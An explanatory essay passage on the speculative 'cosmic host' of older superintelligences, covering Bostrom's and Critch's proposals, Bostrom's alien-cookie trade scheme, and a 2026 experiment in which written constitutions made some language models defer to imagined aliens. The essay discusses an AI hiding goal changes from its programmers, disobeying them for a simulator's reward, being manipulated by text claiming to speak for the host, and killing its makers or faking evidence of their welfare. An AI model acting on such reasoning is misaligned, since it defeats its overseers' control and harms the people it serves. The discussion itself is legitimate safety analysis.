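- We may live in a simulation, in which case somebody runs it.
- The universe may be infinite, or so large that advanced civilisations almost certainly exist somewhere. (Bostrom doubts that the part we can observe contains any.)
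- There may be many universes, as some theories in physics predict.
- There may be a god, or several.
- Humans may build a superintelligence that later becomes part of a host.

The many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics can affect the first of these by changing the chance that we are simulated. Suppose a quantum coin toss decides whether anyone runs a million simulations of our history. If only one result happens, and we reject SIA, the chance that we are simulated is about 50 per cent. If both results happen in different branches, all but about two in a million of the people who see what we see are simulated. Bostrom points out that this needn't change what an impartial agent should do, because the expected amount of simulation is the same either way.

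The host may also care about places it can't reach or has chosen not to control. Bostrom imagines parents who hope their child will take over the family farm but wouldn't inject the child with a drug that guaranteed it. The host could still influence such places through what it does elsewhere. For example, if a newcomer wants forests everywhere, an elder could choose to plant some in its own galaxy only if it predicts that the newcomer will behave well. The newcomer might also come under the host's control later, such as when the two meet.

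Members of the host could share some rules even if they want different things. For example, two countries at war may both want an arbitrator strong enough to make them stop. Advanced societies might also develop towards similar values. Bostrom even allows that nearly all failed attempts to align an AI, including those on different planets, might produce AIs that share a goal.

### Being a good cosmic citizen

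If the host rewards those who follow its norms, a newcomer has a selfish reason to follow them. Bostrom thinks there are moral reasons too. If everyone else in your train sleeping compartment wants the window open, you may have reason to leave it open even if you are strong enough to close it. Morality might also consist partly of norms like these. If moral truths don't depend on what anyone wants, minds that know far more than we do about everything else probably know more about morality as well.

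A good cosmic citizen would cooperate with others, help settle their disputes, and use only a permitted share of its resources for its own purposes. Its makers couldn't decide alone what share was fair. In the border case worked out earlier, the elder holds 27 times as much space as the newcomer. The newcomer would have half the votes if each civilisation had one, but less than 4 per cent if votes were allocated by energy. Bostrom thinks we shouldn't insist on whichever system we like best.

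He expects the host to care more about how cooperative a new AI is than about what it wants. Human values may be an advantage, because most of us would much rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1 per cent chance of 100. An AI that always wanted more would be a worse neighbour. But if misaligned AIs all shared a goal and made up most of the host, the host might prefer that humanity's attempt at alignment fail too.

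Bostrom also tentatively concludes that the host would dislike delays that make it much more likely that we never build a superintelligence. He would worry less about a leading developer pausing for six months to check its safety work than about a six-month worldwide ban, because competitors would soon catch up with the developer, while the ban might become permanent. If a delay didn't add to that risk, the host might prefer that we solve alignment first. This argument infers a lot about the wishes of beings that nobody has identified, and it would be a poor reason to oppose a pause that was otherwise a good idea.

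### Acausal normalcy

Andrew Critch expects something similar, which he calls acausal normalcy. He thinks an AI should ask what nearly all distant civilisations could agree on, because working out a separate deal with each would waste effort. Each civilisation would also influence the answer, for example by refusing certain kinds of trade. Critch regards moral philosophy as humanity's rough attempt at this kind of reasoning.

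He thinks that respect for boundaries is probably among the most widely shared norms. His examples of boundaries include cell membranes, garden fences and national borders, and respecting one means getting consent before crossing it. Almost any living thing or society has boundaries, so civilisations that have never met could all think of this norm. It would require aliens to get our consent before visiting Earth or filling our region of space with copies of themselves.

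If civilisations each try to work out what the others will agree to, their reasoning about one another could go on forever. Critch uses Payor's lemma to show that it needn't. Let E be the statement "everyone obeys the norm", and suppose every civilisation obeys the norm if it can prove that "if E is provable, then E is true".

1. If E is true, then it is also true that "if E is provable, E is true".
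2. So anyone with a proof of E can extend it into a proof of "if E is provable, E is true".
3. Under the rule, a proof of that second statement makes everyone obey. So if E is provable, E is true.
4. Steps 1 to 3 prove the statement that the rule asks for, so everyone obeys.

The proof works for any norm, however arbitrary. It shows that civilisations that already have the rule can coordinate without exchanging messages, but it doesn't show which norm they would choose or why an older superintelligence would have such a rule.

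Boundaries on Earth last partly because people who cross them risk punishment or resistance. A burglar may go to prison, and an invading army usually has to fight another army. Humans couldn't punish or resist an older superintelligence that visited without permission. Critch himself doubts that AIs would automatically discover and obey acausal norms, and he doesn't offer them as a solution to AI safety.

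Critch thinks boundaries would still matter even if civilisations instead merged all their goals into one. He argues that they would first have to agree on how to merge, and on what to do about a member that had exaggerated its preferences to get more weight, and he sees these as questions about boundaries too.

Critch's norm of leaving others alone is much easier to follow than Bostrom's norm of promoting their preferences, because only the second requires knowing what they want. Critch also expects that no widely shared norm would require a species to stop existing, since most species that exist want to continue. Bostrom, by contrast, says that an AI fully aligned with the host would, in the extreme case, shut itself down if it decided that the host would prefer this.

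### Can anyone work out the norms?

Bostrom's advice is useful only if older minds reason in ways we would recognise, can coordinate, and care about places like ours. Their preferences must also give us a reason to comply, and a new AI must be able to discover those preferences. If each condition is 80 per cent likely given the ones before it, the chance that all five hold is about 33 per cent.

Discovering what older superintelligences prefer looks like the hardest part. Dolphins and octopuses do well in their surroundings without building radio telescopes, and an alien mind could likewise run a galaxy without anything like our idea of fairness. Some civilisations might sleep for billions of years until the universe is cooler and computing takes less energy. If the others agreed on norms in the meantime, the sleepers might reject them on waking.

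One proposed list of norms that any cooperative civilisation would share includes accurate beliefs, concern for everyone who can suffer, special priority for extreme suffering, cooperation with similar minds, and caution about irreversible acts. Many human philosophers already recommend all of these. The list may be right, but it could also describe its author's own values, and nobody can compare it with what aliens think.

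The elders might also be hostile, or at war with each other. If one elder forces the rest to obey a rule, a newcomer may have good reason to obey it too, but that reason is fear of punishment rather than morality, and the newcomer might do better with a policy of refusing threats. If the elders disagree, following one side's rules could offend the other. And if civilisations hide because any of them might strike first (the "dark forest" idea), a newcomer that announced its good citizenship could invite an attack. Leaving others alone is safer in all these cases, because it doesn't require the newcomer to take sides or announce anything.

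A friendly AI could defer to the elders a little without giving up much. Suppose it controls 100 galaxies and uses 10 of them as it thinks the elders would want. If its makers' utility is the square root of the number of galaxies left for them, they lose about 5 per cent of it, even if the elders don't exist. Complete deference is far riskier, because an AI that thought it 60 per cent likely that the elders wanted humans replaced would replace them, despite a 40 per cent chance of being wrong. It would no longer be a friendly AI unless its makers, on reflection, would have wanted that.

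Bostrom suggests we could keep resources in reserve until we hear from the host or know nearly as much as it does. This seems wiser than acting on a guess, though he warns that the host may want some things from us now. He also accepts that, without a message from the host, we can learn its moral views only by thinking about morality ourselves. The opinion we reach that way is our own, though it can help to imagine how a wiser mind would judge a dispute, just as it can help to imagine how a neutral stranger would.

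### Tests on language models

*ECL pilled models write constitutions for ASI* describes the results of a project from early 2026 that tried writing the cosmic host into instructions for language models. ("ASI" is artificial superintelligence, and "ECL pilled" means having come to believe in evidential cooperation.) The experimenter started with 37 clauses modelled on the principles the AI company Anthropic had published for its models. Language models played six ethical delegates, who proposed changes to each clause. The project's website, *Cosmic Host Moral Parliament*, lists them as a Kantian, a consequentialist, a contractualist, a virtue ethicist, a follower of Japan's Kyoto School, and a delegate for the cosmic host.

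A model then combined the proposals into two constitutions, one assuming a 10 per cent chance that the host was real and the other a 90 per cent chance. Various models read one of these, or neither, and answered 30 moral dilemmas based on science fiction, fantasy and indigenous myths. In each dilemma, they chose between human welfare, reducing suffering, and the host's presumed norms. Most models answered the set three times.

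Google's Gemini 3 Pro chose the host's option 18 per cent of the time with no constitution and 35 per cent of the time with the 90 per cent constitution. With the 10 per cent constitution, its figure fell by 15 percentage points. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 chose the host's option 7 per cent of the time with no constitution, and the 90 per cent constitution raised this by only 3 points. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 chose the host's option less often with the 90 per cent constitution than with none.

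Gemini 3 Pro moved even further, by 25 points, after reading a constitution that left out aliens and simulations and dealt mainly with how to choose a policy that many agents might share. The experimenter took this as evidence that Gemini was responding to the decision theory and not just to the mention of aliens. But this constitution also left out a rule that put preventing severe suffering above everything else, which may explain some of the difference. In one dilemma, the host's option left trillions of simulated beings in agony, and several models turned against that option after reading the 90 per cent constitution, which contained the rule.

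The project also had models discuss Bostrom's paper. In a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.1, the copy instructed to be slightly more sympathetic to the cosmic host abandoned its position by about the 24th turn. In a panel discussion, Gemini 3 Pro misread the 10 per cent constitution as giving the host a 90 per cent chance, and accused the other models of hallucinating when they corrected it.

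The samples are small, and language models wrote both the constitutions and the dilemmas, so the results may mostly show how models respond to science fiction. *ECL pilled models write constitutions for ASI* suggests checking whether a constitution of similar length with scrambled reasoning has the same effect. The tests can't show what elders want, but they suggest that a few pages of text can make some models defer more to beings that nobody has observed. Anyone who claimed to speak for the host could exploit this, a kind of attack that Gemini called the "False God Exploit" during one of the discussions.

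### Should an AI think about aliens at all?

An AI has to think about older superintelligences to follow their norms. Yudkowsky thinks designers should prevent such thinking unless they are extremely confident in the AI's values and robustness. He worries that a simulated alien could break out or suffer, and that the AI's own model of an alien could manipulate it.

Suppose an AI imagines a distant paperclip maximiser and concludes that the maximiser will do something terrible unless the AI changes its own goal to making paperclips and hides the change from its programmers. If the AI gives in, humans lose control of it, even though no alien has done anything and the paperclip maximiser may not exist.

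An AI could also come to believe that a distant superintelligence is simulating it. Suppose the AI expects a hostile superintelligence to run 999 simulations for every real copy of the AI, and to reward the simulated copies that disobey their programmers. It would then put the chance that its programmers are real at one in a thousand, and might disobey them to get the reward. This could happen even if the superintelligence never ran any simulations, as long as the AI believed that it would.

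A policy of refusing threats would protect an AI from some of this, but only if the AI adopted it before it started imagining aliens. The policy would also have to cover bribes, since the simulator in this example is offering a reward.

Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, wasn't worried about a simulated superintelligence breaking out. He thought that warnings that sound crazy need much stronger grounds, or AI researchers will stop listening to the warnings that matter. Yudkowsky replied that he was thinking of an AI that already has enough computing power to be dangerous and is safe only because its goals lead it to use a fraction of that power, and that a hostile mind inside it wouldn't limit itself that way. He agreed that he wouldn't start with this problem when talking to sceptics.

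It may be hard to stop a capable AI from thinking about aliens, because it could reach the subject just by asking why the sky looks empty. Still, Yudkowsky's advice to prevent this seems right for an AI that only carries out limited tasks for people. The advice can't be right forever for a friendly AI that has to protect humanity on its own judgment, because that AI may one day meet an older superintelligence. Designers could first build an AI that ignores aliens, then let a later one consider them once there are good reasons to trust its values.

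### Borrowing values from aliens

Bostrom had earlier proposed nearly the opposite in *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification* (2014), as a last resort for people who must build a superintelligence before they know how to give it human values. They would make it want to follow the lead of alien AIs, hoping that some of those AIs have values close to ours.

The AI could copy whatever it thinks the aliens build, but its programmers would then have to define what makes a good copy. A crude physical measure, for example, would rate a large person as more similar to a cylinder of the same size than to a small person. Alternatively, the AI could work out what program the aliens would send if it could ask them for instructions. Some aliens might send a program that looks after the AI's builders, and others one that serves themselves.

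Bostrom's main proposal uses acausal trade. The designers would give the AI an extra goal of having each alien AI make a "cookie", such as a particular one-megabyte file. The AI can't satisfy this goal by making cookies itself, but any alien superintelligence could make one with almost no effort. In return, the AI would do some of what the aliens want. Bostrom calls the goal porous because, like a sponge, it covers a large volume but leaves most of it free for other uses.

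Leaving out a tiny term that matters only when the AI's main goal is worth nothing, the AI's utility is

U = U₁ × (1 + γ × U₂)

where U₁ measures success at the main goal, U₂ is the fraction of alien AIs that make a cookie, and γ sets how much the cookies matter. (A separate formula covers negative values of U₁.) Suppose the designers fail to give the AI human values, so that U₁ just counts paperclips. The AI controls 100 billion galaxies, and γ is 0.1.

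1. If 1 per cent of alien AIs make a cookie, the AI's utility rises by 0.1 × 0.01, or 0.1 per cent. The AI would give up as many as 100 million galaxies for this.
2. Suppose the aliens get only 1 per cent of that amount, or a million galaxies' worth of influence.
3. If 1 per cent of the aliens care about species like ours, and they use 1 per cent of their influence to help us, humans get 100 galaxies.

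In Bostrom's paper, the AI gives up a billion galaxies and humans get a thousand, but his formula implies they would get only 100. Even 100 galaxies would be an excellent result for people who had just accidentally built a paperclip maximiser.

The file would have to be easy for a superintelligence to guess but hard for a civilisation like ours, which couldn't offer the AI much. The guess needn't be exact, because a superintelligence could easily make a septillion different files. Human DNA would be a poor choice, even though only aliens very like us would have it. In a sparsely populated universe, nobody else has it. If the universe is crowded enough for somebody to have it, other species with nearly every similar kind of genome also build AIs, so an alien could make almost any DNA file and find an AI that wanted it.

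Counting the cookies is difficult too. If U₂ were the fraction of all regions of space with a cookie, and only one region in 10^200 had a superintelligence, the aliens could hardly change U₂, so the AI would ignore them. If U₂ were the fraction of all superintelligences that make a cookie, an alien could gain influence by making many copies of itself. Bostrom suggests counting only AIs that arose independently, though an alien could then gain influence by preventing others from arising.

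Too many trading partners would also be a problem. Suppose the AI offers influence worth a million stars, and making a cookie uses a billionth of a star's worth of resources. If 10^15 aliens each made one, together they would use a million stars' worth of resources, as much as they gained. Bostrom would have the AI count only cookies that came from a limited number of nearby AIs and were made specifically to trade with it. The second condition keeps it from getting cookies without a trade when aliens make the same file for somebody else.

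The plan requires designers who can define a superintelligence and an independent origin in code but can't define human welfare. It also gives the AI a strong reason to imagine alien minds and please them, which Yudkowsky warns against. If those minds wanted suffering, the result could be worse than a universe of paperclips. The plan is therefore worth considering only if the designers expect to fail otherwise and have good reason to think that kind aliens would have more influence than cruel ones.

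### Sparing the makers as insurance

Even a misaligned AI might spare its makers in case a stronger observer, such as an older superintelligence or a simulator, might judge it by how it had treated them. Keeping humans alive would use few resources, and the AI could still kill them later, whereas killing them now might be irreversible.

Suppose keeping humans alive uses one star system, and the AI would lose 100 billion if it killed them and met an elder that disapproved. Sparing them is then worthwhile if the chance of meeting such an elder is above one in 100 billion. But another elder might punish the AI for leaving potential rivals alive, and a simulator might be looking for ruthless AIs to reward. If these observers are just as likely, they cancel out the reason to spare humans, and the AI may have little evidence about which kind is more likely.

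The answer also depends on the AI's decision theory. A causal agent would spare humans only if it thought somebody might find out and respond, or that humans would be useful. An evidential agent might see its own mercy as a sign that stronger AIs are merciful, but it might also see its ruthlessness as a sign that it is the kind of AI that survives. A functional or updateless agent has a stronger reason for mercy if it thinks similar AIs elsewhere face the same choice, and if it would benefit from their restraint.

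Older superintelligences may not care how a new AI treats its makers. Governments sometimes object to how other countries treat whales, but they rarely fight over it. A superintelligence that had killed its own makers would have even less reason to object. But Soares roughly guesses that only a third of advanced species destroy themselves with misaligned AI. If so, most older superintelligences might at least sympathise with a species in our position. The new AI might also decide that humans were too dangerous to spare because they could build a rival.

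If an older superintelligence could read the AI's code, it could check directly whether the AI would keep a deal, without considering how the AI had treated humans. The AI might refuse to show its code for fear of revealing weaknesses, and instead offer the survival of its human makers as evidence of restraint. But if it spared them only because it feared somebody might be watching, their survival is weak evidence of how it would act when it believed nobody was.

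The AI could also kill everyone and fake evidence that they were well. Faking would save it less than one star system, so if it would lose 100 billion when caught, faking would be worthwhile only if it were almost certain to succeed. But if elders couldn't tell real evidence from fake, they would have no reason to give the AI credit for either.

Even an elder that checked carefully might check only whether humans were alive, and the AI could then keep a few in miserable conditions. Or it might keep no one alive and store brain scans instead. Soares thought an unfriendly AI might keep such scans for sale, but they would also work as insurance. They would take far less space than living people, couldn't build a rival AI, and would let the AI bring people back if an elder asked for them. An AI that wanted only to keep its options open would therefore have more reason to store scans of us than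 to let us live.
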